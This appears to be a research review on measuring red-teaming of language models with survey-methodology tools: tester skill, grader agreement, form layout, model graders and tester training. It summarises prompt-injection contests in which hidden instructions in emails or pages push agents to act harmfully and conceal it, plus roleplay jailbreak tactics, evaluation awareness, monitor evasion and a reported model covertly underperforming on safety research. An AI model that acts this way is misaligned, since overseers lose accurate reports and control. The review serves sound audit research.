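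The timing of attacks can also skew comparisons between models. Anthropic needed data from attacks on the prompted model to build the rejection-sampling and RLHF models, so some of the attacks must have come before those models existed. Workers could be randomly assigned only among the models available at the time. If workers improved with practice, or if the weaker ones left, the later models faced more skilled attackers on average. An intercept for each worker corrects for weaker workers leaving, but not for improvement with practice.

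### Contests

Results also vary widely between participants in public contests. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes an AI red-teaming contest with 217 active participants, a third of whom solved all eleven tasks. Thirty-nine people found their first solution within an hour, while 68 took more than a day. Some of the slower participants may have started late, so the times could exaggerate differences in skill.

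*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents across 13 models. Participants hid instructions in the emails, web pages or code that an agent read during a task, trying to make it do something harmful without revealing it to the user. Success rates ran from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers concluded that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

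They also checked whether this had distorted the ranking of models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates, so the number of attackers is unlikely to explain the ranking. The check is weaker evidence against an effect from who the attackers were, since two groups of 140 can contain different experts. Participants could switch freely between models, but they could not single out a famous one because the organisers hid the models' names and in effect randomised which model each person saw first.

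Testers could also affect the figures through their choice of what to submit, because the contest rules let them try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to send it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2 percent of all attempts, but 12.8 percent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used all attempts as the denominator, which keeps a cautious submitter from looking more skilled than a careless one. However, a successful attack still counts as a failure if the participant did not recognise it and so did not submit it.

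Comparing red-team exercises is even harder. Feffer and colleagues found that success rates changed with the wording of the instructions, even with the same automated attacker.

### Paying testers for new failures

In the studies so far, testers who made many attempts were free to repeat themselves and one another. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, conducted with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet in April and July 2025, on whether a bonus for novelty would make testers' attempts more varied. The researchers recruited 521 people for the first and 554 for the second through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model chosen for its loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text.

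A moderation program from OpenAI scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program scored novelty, or how much the reply differed in meaning from the most similar earlier reply in the same experimental group. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus proportional to their best score in each chat. The others saw both scores, and their bonus depended on the two multiplied together.

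The first experiment multiplied the novelty group's bonus by a number below 1, so people in that group could expect to earn less. The researchers therefore rescaled novelty to lie between 1 and 2 in the second experiment, so that the novelty group could expect to earn more. If lower pay had caused a poor result in the first experiment, the second should have reversed it.

| Average score | First experiment, harassment bonus | First experiment, novelty bonus | Second experiment, harassment bonus | Second experiment, novelty bonus |
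|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Both times, people who could earn the novelty bonus produced replies that were no more novel and noticeably less harassing. The evidence is stronger for the drop in harassment (two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016) than for the drop in the combined score, the main outcome (0.050 and 0.074). Walter calls both drops in the combined score significant, but the second misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

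Effort does not seem to explain the result. In the second experiment, the two groups sent almost the same number of messages per chat, 9.7 and 9.5, and the drop in harassment remained. Walter suggests that participants could not attend to two goals at once. In support of this, people in the novelty group got replies that were less harassing than the others did, even when they used the same tactics. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure attention directly.

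Among clearly harassing replies, those with a harassment score above 0.5, average novelty in the first experiment was 0.425 with the novelty bonus and 0.406 without it. The second experiment showed a similar gap. But this comparison leaves out failed attempts, and the bonus changed how many attempts failed. The people who still succeeded under the bonus scheme, which was harder, may have been better testers to begin with.

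Walter split each group of testers at the median performance bonus and found that the upper half had produced nearly all of the combined score, with or without the novelty bonus. Walter concludes that recruiting skilled testers matters more than designing their incentives.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Bonuses depended on scores, so people with above-median bonuses were bound to have higher scores. Three chats per person are also too few to separate skill from luck. If every participant had a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each chat, 51 percent would fail in all three and the other 49 percent would have all the successes, so equally skilled people could have produced a similar split. A better test would rank participants on their first two chats and check whether the ranking predicts the third. Anthropic's busiest workers made hundreds of attacks each, which gives a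 much firmer basis for saying that one tester is better than another.

Some evidence suggests that the better testers went beyond the obvious tactics. The most common tactics were hate speech, which appeared in 37 to 48 percent of chats, and insults, which appeared in 36 to 41 percent. In the first experiment, chats with the most popular tactics had average harassment scores between about 0.19 and 0.35. Chats in which people asked for more examples or nastier versions averaged 0.55 or more, and chats with roleplay averaged 0.44 to 0.52. Anthropic's staff had also found the roleplay tactic, which its crowdworkers had missed.

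A language model sorted the chats by tactic, and a chat could contain several. Testers picked their own tactics, so good testers may have been more likely to try roleplay and also more skilled at everything else. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much a weak tester would gain from copying the tactic.

### A measured share from cybersecurity

The closest published figure to a ρ for attackers comes from *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 33 cybersecurity professionals who had each spent two eight-hour days breaking into a simulated company network. A program sorted their activity into 11 kinds of technique, such as scouting the network or stealing passwords, giving 11 counts per person. Stable differences between people accounted for 25.5 percent of the variance in those counts.

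That is more than ten times the usual survey figure, and it comes from skilled attackers with plenty of time. But it measures how active they were. Someone who scans the network constantly has high counts whether or not the scanning helps the attack, and scouting made up 71 percent of recorded activity. Success rates could vary between testers much less than this, or much more.

The unit also differs. In an audit, ρ describes how alike two attempts by the same tester are, but Kim and colleagues compared a person's total for one technique with the same person's total for another. Putting 0.255 into the design effect for Anthropic's data would reduce the effective sample from 38,961 attacks to about 300, and the cybersecurity study doesn't justify that calculation. Its sample was also small because the researchers had to exclude 31 other people whose data were incomplete.

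The observation that experts are not interchangeable probably does transfer to model audits. Psychological tests that participants took beforehand predicted their use of techniques, but whether they had entered the contest's expert or open division did not significantly predict it. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did less scouting and moved more often from one machine to another inside the network. An organiser who hires only professionals may therefore still get a team whose members work in very different ways. With 33 people, though, the study could easily have missed an effect of expertise.

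### How far graders agree

Someone also has to decide whether an attack succeeded, and people disagree about that. Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each transcript on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the original workers had used. They summarised the agreement with Fleiss's kappa, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

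Observed agreement is how often two people give the same transcript the same grade. Chance agreement is how often two grades would match if they came from randomly chosen transcripts. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 with the original worker counted as a fourth rater. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the grades to success (3 or 4) and failure (0, 1 or 2). Part of the gain comes from the change of scale itself, because Fleiss's kappa treats 3 versus 4 as the same amount of disagreement as 0 versus 4, while the simpler scale counts 3 and 4 as agreement.

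With a kappa of 0.49, two graders would give opposite verdicts on nearly one transcript in four if 35 percent of attacks succeed. They would agree by chance 54.5 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 puts their actual agreement at about 77 percent. For yes-or-no grades, kappa is also roughly the share of variance due to differences between transcripts. About half of the variation in a single grade therefore came from the transcript, and the rest depended on who was grading or when.

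Agreement was highest, at 0.55, among the three reviewers alone. Testers may be poor judges of their own attacks, perhaps because they know what they were trying to achieve. Or the reviewers may have agreed more because they were a more uniform group. They all came from Upwork, whereas most of the testers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The reviewers also shared a chat channel where they could discuss their work, which may have led them to a shared standard, though not necessarily the right one.

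The choice of grader also changed one of the study's main findings, the comparison of models, which adjusting for the testers had left intact. By the workers' own ratings, no kind of model became clearly harder to attack as it grew. RLHF models showed that trend only in the program's harmlessness scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that these models had an advantage on that measure, because Anthropic had trained them to maximise harmlessness scores from a program of this kind.

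### Strictness, lapses and real disagreement

A single kappa doesn't show why graders disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes using a method from survey research and psychology. Some items are ambiguous, and even careful people get them wrong. Some people have stable tendencies, like a person without medical knowledge who keeps rejecting a true claim about vitamin D. Anyone can make a mistake when tired or distracted, then get the same item right the next day. The researchers found evidence of all three causes in a dataset of language judgements that several people had labelled.

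A grader's lapses affect an audit's results less than the grader's strictness does. Like an interviewer's random slips, lapses mostly average out, at least if they are as likely to add a failure to the count as to remove one.

Suppose the failure rates that different graders report for identical transcripts have a standard deviation of 5 points. If three graders share the work equally, differences in their strictness alone give the audit's failure rate a standard error of 2.9 points, whether they grade 300 transcripts or 30,000. With thirty graders, it would be 0.9 points. The 5-point figure is invented, but an auditor could measure the real one by having every grader mark the same set of transcripts. Having them mark some of those transcripts again weeks later would show how much of the disagreement comes from lapses.

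There may also be no single right answer. Chew and colleagues have a second version of their model for tasks on which people can reasonably disagree, such as judging hate speech. Anthropic's study arguably set such a task, because it let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. If so, a low kappa partly reflects real disagreement about what counts as harm. Training graders to agree would hide that disagreement, and the resulting failure rate would be measured against whichever standard the trainer preferred.

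### The layout of the grading form

Labels depend on the form as well as the person filling it in. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, which differed only in how they arranged the two questions.

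| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

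The share of tweets labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher with one layout than with another, although the tweets were identical. The single-screen layout gave the lowest figures for both labels, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, they found less of whatever they were looking for on the second pass, which the researchers suggest may be due to fatigue.

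Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with red-team transcripts. These are longer than tweets, and graders often answer several questions about each one, such as whether the reply was harmful, whether it broke a rule and how useful it would be to a criminal. The order and grouping of those questions would probably matter at least as much. If so, two audits with equally skilled testers and the same definition of harm could report different failure rates because their grading forms differ.

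### Programs as graders

Using a language model as the grader removes some of this variation and adds other kinds. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label those same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs varied whether the model got the two questions together or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. When a model repeated the task under one design, its labels agreed closely across runs, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was only 0.54.

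The share of tweets that models labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and the task design. Some of the models were small or old, but the newer ones also disagreed on the rate. Among designs that didn't ask for confidence, the task's layout changed the models' hate speech rates 1.9 times as much as it had changed people's. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points but raised the models' share by nearly 3. An auditor therefore can't learn how a grading program will behave by testing the form on people.

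Reiter and colleagues express the loss of precision as a design effect. For hate speech, it was 110.6 when they included variation from the choice of model and task design, so the 3,000 tweets had an effective sample size of about 27. The comparable design effect for the human layouts was 13 to 15, which excludes differences between individual people.

Most audits use one grading program with one prompt, so their results can't show how much the grades would change with a different program or prompt. If the program tends to be too strict or too lenient, that biases the grade of every attempt. This bias may do little harm when an auditor compares two models, provided the program treats both models' replies alike. It matters more when the auditor reports an absolute failure rate, or compares this year's audit with last year's if the grader has changed.

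Some failures take less judgement to grade. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program could check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as marking an important email as read. Seven of the 41 scenarios relied on that check alone. In most of the others, a second judge also scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent's final message hid what had happened, with 7 as the pass mark. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

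## How a model reacts to the person testing it

Testers differ in what they do, such as how long they persist and which tactics they know. Survey respondents also react to who an interviewer is, or seems to be. In a 1968 study of about 500 Black households in the Detroit area, 35 percent of the people questioned by a white interviewer said they could trust most white people, compared with 7 percent of those questioned by a Black interviewer. Sudman and Bradburn (1974) reviewed this study and many others in *Response Effects in Surveys* and concluded that such effects depend on the question's topic. In Detroit, the interviewer's race explained a quarter of the variance on a scale of militancy, but it explained at least 2 percent on only five of 76 questions unrelated to race. The Black interviewers were professionals and the white ones were students, so race was not the only difference.

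*Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys* (Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes) describes two ways an interviewer's race could affect answers. Respondents may politely avoid criticising a group the interviewer belongs to, or the interviewer may affect what comes to mind while they are still forming an opinion. Both depend on what respondents perceive. Pew Research Center (2017) found that people's answers to some sensitive questions about race, but not others, depended on what race they believed their telephone interviewer to be. A voice can be enough to form that belief. The same paper by Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes cites research in which more than 80 percent of listeners recognised a racially associated accent from the word "hello".

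Respondents may also pick up what an interviewer thinks. In Hungary, interviewers for the European Social Survey filled in the same questionnaire as their respondents, which gave 1,548 pairs to compare. *He Said, She Said* (2026) found that the interviewer's gender had no direct effect on answers about gender roles, but that the interviewer's own attitudes often strongly predicted the respondent's. Interviewers may have let their views show, but people who live in the same area may also think alike. By contrast, IDB's *How Can Interviewer Characteristics Skew Survey Responses?* (2025) reports that people endorse traditional or discriminatory views of women more often when a man asks.

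Interviewers sometimes get different answers because they recruit different people, rather than because people react to them. In 36 telephone polls before the 2008 US presidential election, 43.9 percent of voters who spoke to Black interviewers said they would vote for Barack Obama, compared with 42.0 percent of those who spoke to white ones. Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes attribute 78 percent of this difference to Black interviewers persuading more Black voters to take part.

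### Separating appearance from behaviour

A live interviewer's appearance and behaviour are hard to separate, so researchers have used animated and recorded interviewers to study each on its own. Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Interviewers, Social Identities, and Survey Measurement Error*, assigned each of 1,735 people, half of them Black and half white, to one of 16 animated interviewers. The same recorded facial movements appeared on faces of different races and genders, so differences in expression could not explain differences in the answers. The interviewer's gender did not affect the answers, but more people expressed strong rather than mild opposition to preferential hiring of Black workers when the interviewer was white, even though the interviewers were clearly not human.

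That effect is modest compared with the Detroit result. Conrad and colleagues also list eleven earlier studies, which together found race-of-interviewer effects on 85 of 145 race-related questions. The true share may be lower, since studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

West, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Interviewer Effects in Live Video and Prerecorded Video Interviewing*, had eight interviewers ask 279 people 36 questions by live video, and had another 345 people answer the same questions from recordings of those interviewers. A recording preserves the face and voice but rules out nods, follow-ups and improvised explanations. The researchers found little significant variation between interviewers in either format, and where there was any, it tended to be slightly larger in live interviews. With only eight interviewers, the study could easily have missed moderate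 differences.

*Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier laboratory experiment that varied an animated interviewer's facial movement and its ability to clarify questions. The 73 participants answered more accurately when the interviewer could clarify questions. They smiled and nodded more when its face moved more, but their answers were no more accurate.

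### Why a shared reaction stays hidden

West and colleagues' experiment also shows how interviewers can agree with each other and still collect wrong answers. People disclosed sensitive information less often to live interviewers than to recordings of the same interviewers. If all eight interviewers inhibited people about equally, their results would match and the intra-interviewer correlation would be close to zero, even though the answers were wrong. The live group had to book an appointment, so some of the gap in disclosure may reflect differences between the people who completed each kind of interview.

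An audit can have the same problem when every tester affects the model in the same way. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 16 percent of conversations with ordinary users, but in only 10 percent when the user mentions safety research. Twenty equally skilled testers make 50 attempts each and mention safety research every time. Apart from chance, each succeeds about 10 percent of the time, so the intra-tester correlation is zero and the audit's estimate is 10 percent, with a margin of error of ±1.9 points. Adding another 20 testers who do the same narrows the margin to ±1.3 points, but the estimate is still 6 points below the rate for ordinary users.

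A survey researcher would need outside records to find such a bias, but an auditor can start a new conversation and leave out the mention of safety research. Even then, it may be unclear which result is right. Sudman and Bradburn discuss an older American study in which 80 percent of union members told working-class interviewers that they favoured the closed shop, a workplace that employs only union members. Only 67 percent said so to the usual interviewers from the polling company Gallup, and the data do not show which figure was closer to the truth. For a model, both rates may be genuine, in which case the auditor has to report the one that matches the users the audit is meant to describe, or report both.

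### What reaches the model

In a written audit, the model receives no face or voice. A tester's race, age or gender can affect the result only through the text, unless the system also takes in speech, images or stored information about the account. But text can carry a lot about its writer:

- a stated identity or job, such as "I'm a nurse"
- dialect, spelling and fluency
- technical vocabulary, which suggests expertise
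- tone, from courteous to threatening
- a view the tester states, or a question that assumes its own answer
- signs of a test, such as an implausible scenario or an abrupt request for something forbidden

A model can react to these cues without feeling embarrassed or wanting to be polite, because its reply depends on the whole conversation. Developers also train models partly on human judgements of which replies are better, and this training can reward agreeing with the user.

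Several experiments have measured how much models defer to a stated view. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. In about 15 percent of cases, the chatbot gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Newer models have replaced all three, but the problem persists. Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own situation also shifted with the direction its interviewers led the conversation. In a 2026 red-teaming study in South Korea, described below, testers used several tactics, one of which was to present a prejudice as true and invite the model to agree. By the testers' own judgement, this tactic worked in 17 of 25 attempts.

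Models also respond to who the user seems to be. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, now long out of date, refused nearly 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated person who was not a native English speaker, and 3.6 percent when there was no biography. Users don't have to state their identity to get different answers. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that identity markers in a user's writing altered models' answers on subjects including medicine, politics and salaries. A team of highly educated testers writing standard English, however large, could therefore miss how a model treats other people.

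### The purpose of the work and signs of a test

A model may also react to why someone seems to be asking. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. It did not disclose that its safety work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

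The drop was more than a reaction to a label, since OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI also said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Whatever the cause, if a similar gap appeared in a capability audit, testers who explained that they were doing safety research would record over a third less capability than testers who did not.

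Separately, models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. That model is now old, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

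A model's awareness of a test makes steady results harder to interpret, even though it doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The scores alone can't show whether the two models behave equally well in ordinary use, or whether the newer one behaves worse there and better when it detects a test.

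Testers write differently from other users. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming study at Google DeepMind, grouped conversations by theme to compare its own exercise and two earlier ones with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the flagged conversations but less than 1 percent of the red-team ones. Differences between the models' writing styles may have affected the grouping, but a gap this wide suggests that red-teamers share habits that a model could learn to recognise, and that hiring more red-teamers would not remove those habits.

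### Matching testers and graders to the harm

STAR also tested whether it matters if testers and graders belong to the group that a harm concerns. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, averaging about 16 turns. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation, randomly choosing the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which race or gender to target. Members of the targeted group were to make half of these attacks and outsiders the rest.

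Of the study's 313 participants, 286 graded at least one conversation, so most both attacked and graded. Nobody saw the same conversation twice. Two graders normally came from the targeted group, but the researchers gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders: hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
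| Graders: stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Testers: broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Testers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Matching the graders made a clear difference only for hate speech. For the two rules combined, Weidinger and colleagues report 45 percent for members and 30 percent for outsiders in their text, but their tables put outsiders at 38 or 39 percent. Since outsiders' rates for the separate rules were both about 41 percent, the true gap is probably between 4 and 7 points rather than 15. The tests also seem to treat every grade as independent. With two grades per conversation, each grader gave about 58 grades on average, so differences in strictness between graders could make the p-values too small.

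Testers who belonged to the targeted group did not have a significantly different success rate from outsiders. One reason may be that both had the same detailed instructions. Another may be that the model had no information about who belonged to the group unless testers wrote something that revealed it. The success rate does not show whether members and outsiders found different failures.

### Arbitration and the meaning of disagreement

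In STAR, two graders rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Agreement on the full scale was 0.50, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. That is no better than the moderate agreement in Anthropic's crowdworker study.

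Some of the disagreement reflected real differences in perspective. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A majority vote among outsiders would have missed the objections to indirect references and flattering stereotypes.

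Other disagreements came from the rules. Graders differed over whether a fictional story could "promote" a stereotype, whether a disclaimer excused what followed, and whether the model was to blame if the tester had tricked it. An auditor can settle these questions by writing a clearer rule, and should do so before treating the disagreement as a difference between social groups. Weidinger and colleagues found the arbitrators' reasoning impressive because it usually weighed both sides. But they did not test whether arbitration produced better verdicts than a third independent grade, and an arbitrator who has read two arguments is no longer independent of them.

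### When testers attack a stereotype about themselves

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, looked more closely at how such work affects the people who do it. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers, relatives and prospective partners often look down on. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

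The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One who had worked as a private tutor asked for a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university, then disparages the tutor to a friend. Participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such pointed questions. The study can't confirm this, because it had no outsiders for comparison and the participants graded their own attacks. STAR, which included outsiders, found no significant difference in success between insiders and outsiders. Both could be true if personal experience makes attacks more realistic but not more successful.

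The work raised participants' distress and negative feelings, each by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of stigma, and their regard for their group fell, though only just significantly (p = 0.049). Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the study had already screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma. One participant said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry." Another felt shame at repeatedly asking a chatbot to call people like them inferior, even though all their attacks failed.

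Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and many took pride in protecting others. The researchers measured participants only immediately before and after the session, so the results don't show how long the distress lasted. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from attacking a stereotype about oneself rather than from red-teaming in general. Organisers who want an affected group's judgement could ask its members to grade, where STAR found a benefit from matching, and leave the attacks to volunteers from any background. This would spare graders from having to keep provoking the abuse, though they would still have to read it.

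### Varying the cues

Auditors could adapt STAR's random instructions to detect how a model reacts to testers. For each attempt, the tester would receive a card with a randomly chosen stated job, tone, opinion and reason for asking. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts mention a safety test and half state an opinion, with the two assigned independently. If the success rate is near 10 percent, the auditor can use all 1,000 attempts to estimate the effect of each cue to within about 3.7 percentage points. Each tester should work with every setting, so that differences in testers' skill aren't mistaken for effects of the cues.

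Some cues, such as dialect, are hard to fake. A tester who imitates a dialect may produce a caricature, which is a reason to recruit people who speak it. Too many settings also burden the tester, and Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five. For opening messages, the auditor can avoid acting by sending the same request repeatedly and changing only the sentence about the user, much as Conrad and colleagues put the same movements on different faces. This control is weaker in longer conversations, because the model's first reply affects what the tester writes next.

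Auditors should record the cues even when they do not vary them, including the system's standing instructions and anything it has stored about the account. Otherwise, nobody can check whether a change in the failure rate came from the model or from how the testers presented themselves. All of STAR's participants lived in the United States, so even its carefully mixed team could share blind spots that recruiting another 200 Americans would not have corrected.

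## Instructions, training and supervision

Organisers can't easily change a tester's background, but they can decide what to tell testers, how to train them and how closely to check their work. Survey organisations have used instructions, training and supervision for decades to make interviewers behave alike. They have tested these measures less often than one might expect, and almost none of the evidence comes from people who audit models.

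### The rules of standardized interviewing

The classic statement of the rules is *Standardized Survey Interviewing*, a 1990 book by Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione. Interviewers should read questions as written, probe without leading, record answers as given, and show neither approval nor disapproval.

Trainers turn these rules into habits. Alcser and colleagues recommend a prepared list of follow-ups, such as "Could you explain what you mean by that?" An interviewer may encourage a respondent with "That's useful information" but should avoid "okay", which can sound like agreement. If a respondent asks what a word means and the organisers have supplied no definition, the interviewer repeats the question. If the question has fixed options, the interviewer asks the respondent to choose one and does not guess which is closest to their answer.

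Probes are where an interviewer can most easily put words into someone's mouth. Here are invented examples for a person and a model:

| Incomplete answer | Leading probe | Neutral probe |
|---|---|---|
| A person says they had "a few" drinks last week | "So about three?" | "How many would that be?" |
| A model says a medicine is safe "in moderate amounts" | "So two tablets an hour would be fine?" | "What amount do you mean?" |

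A leading probe suggests an answer that the respondent only has to confirm. A person may agree out of politeness or to finish sooner, and models also tend to agree with users.

Some rules for survey interviewers carry over to audits better than others. Software can record a conversation with a model word for word, and the rule to read questions as written applies only when testers work from fixed prompts. Neutrality matters because even thanking a model for a half-compliant answer can affect its next reply.

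Leading the model is harder to judge because red-teamers may do it on purpose, since real users also lead models. It is an error when the organiser wants to know what the model would say without the hint, as in an interview about its preferences or a check on its medical advice. Instructions therefore need to specify which follow-ups testers may use, whether or not they should follow a script.

*Observing interviewer performance in slices or by traces* (Wuyts and Loosveldt, 2022) discusses studies that compared answers to factual questions with outside records and found that misreading the question was on the whole unrelated to accuracy. Leading behaviour, however, did threaten the quality of answers. Experiments have also shown that slightly different wording can shift the distribution of answers, so misreading is not always harmless. Still, an organiser with only an hour for training should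 probably spend it on follow-up questions rather than on reading questions exactly as written.

### What training achieves

In *The Application of Evidence-Based Methods in Survey Methodology*, Daikeler (2019) combined more than 60 experimental comparisons from 19 publications. Each compared trained interviewers with people who had no training or only a short briefing, or compared the same interviewers before and after a course.

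| Outcome | Comparisons | Average improvement (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who agreed to take part | 22 | 5 | −1 to 11 |
| Fewer unanswered questions | 12 | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Answers recorded correctly | 14 | 7 | 1 to 12 |
| Correct probes | 12 | 16 | 6 to 25 |
| Questions read correctly | 6 | 29 | 10 to 47 |
| Questions administered correctly overall | 4 | 40 | 6 to 75 |

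The averages all favour training, although the interval for taking part just includes zero. Daikeler and Bosnjak (2020) published a version of this analysis as a book chapter, with 14 studies and the same general conclusion.

The 40-point gain in the last row needs the most caution because it averages four comparisons from two very different publications. Two comparisons, with gains of 78 and 62 points, come from a training system for people who interview children in investigations. The other two, with gains of 14 and 7 points, come from a 1954 experiment with opinion interviewers. The average is weak evidence of what a course for testers would achieve.

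The figures for reading, probing and recording have the opposite problem, because all 32 comparisons come from a single experiment by Fowler and Mangione. Its gains in correct reading alone ranged from 4 to 54 points. According to Olbrich's *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys* (2024), this experiment and a Belgian one by Billiet and Loosveldt (1988) compared basic with extensive training and tested the effect of tape-recording the interviews. Tape-recording improved data quality, but how much depended on the interviewers' training. In Billiet and Loosveldt's nine comparisons, trained interviewers' rates of unanswered questions were 1 to 12 points lower. The 1954 experiment found no difference on that measure.

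Daikeler also found a disproportionate number of significant results in the literature, which suggests that some experiments with disappointing results were never published. The true gains may therefore be smaller than those in the table.

Nine research teams contributed comparisons on winning people's cooperation, but only one contributed any on reading questions, probing or recording answers. The results on cooperation range from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 44. *Interviewer Training Guidelines of Multinational Survey Programs* (Ackermann-Piek, Silber and colleagues, 2020) sorts the training literature into studies with large benefits, small benefits and none. Its example of no significant benefit is an experiment by Schnell and Trappmann (2006), who tested training in how to avoid refusals during the German part of the European Social Survey. In Daikeler's data, the training's effect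 was 2 points, with an interval from −2 to 6.

Training interviewers to gain cooperation somewhat resembles preparing red-teamers to respond to refusals, although nobody has to persuade a model to take part in an audit. Interviewers learn the usual kinds of objection, work out which kind they are hearing, and respond in their own words. The longer they keep the conversation going, the more they learn about the person's concerns. A tester could likewise learn to distinguish a refusal based on the topic from one based on missing context, and choose the next message accordingly. The survey results are a reason not to expect too much from this, since the average gain was about 5 points even with people.

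The evidence on how long training should last is weak. Courses of up to five hours raised participation by an average of 4 points, and those of five to ten hours by 7, but both intervals include zero. Daikeler recommends five to ten hours on avoiding refusals and at least eleven on everything else. These are reasonable starting points for a survey, but the data are too sparse to show they are optimal and include no estimate for testers.

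How interviewers spend their training time may matter more than the amount. Courses with practice and feedback raised participation by 13 points on average. Daikeler also reports that interviewers administered more questions correctly after courses that combined online and classroom teaching, but that finding rests on the same four comparisons as the 40-point average. Online teaching did not exist in 1954, so the result in effect compares modern training for investigators with a much older course for pollsters, and many other differences between them could explain it.

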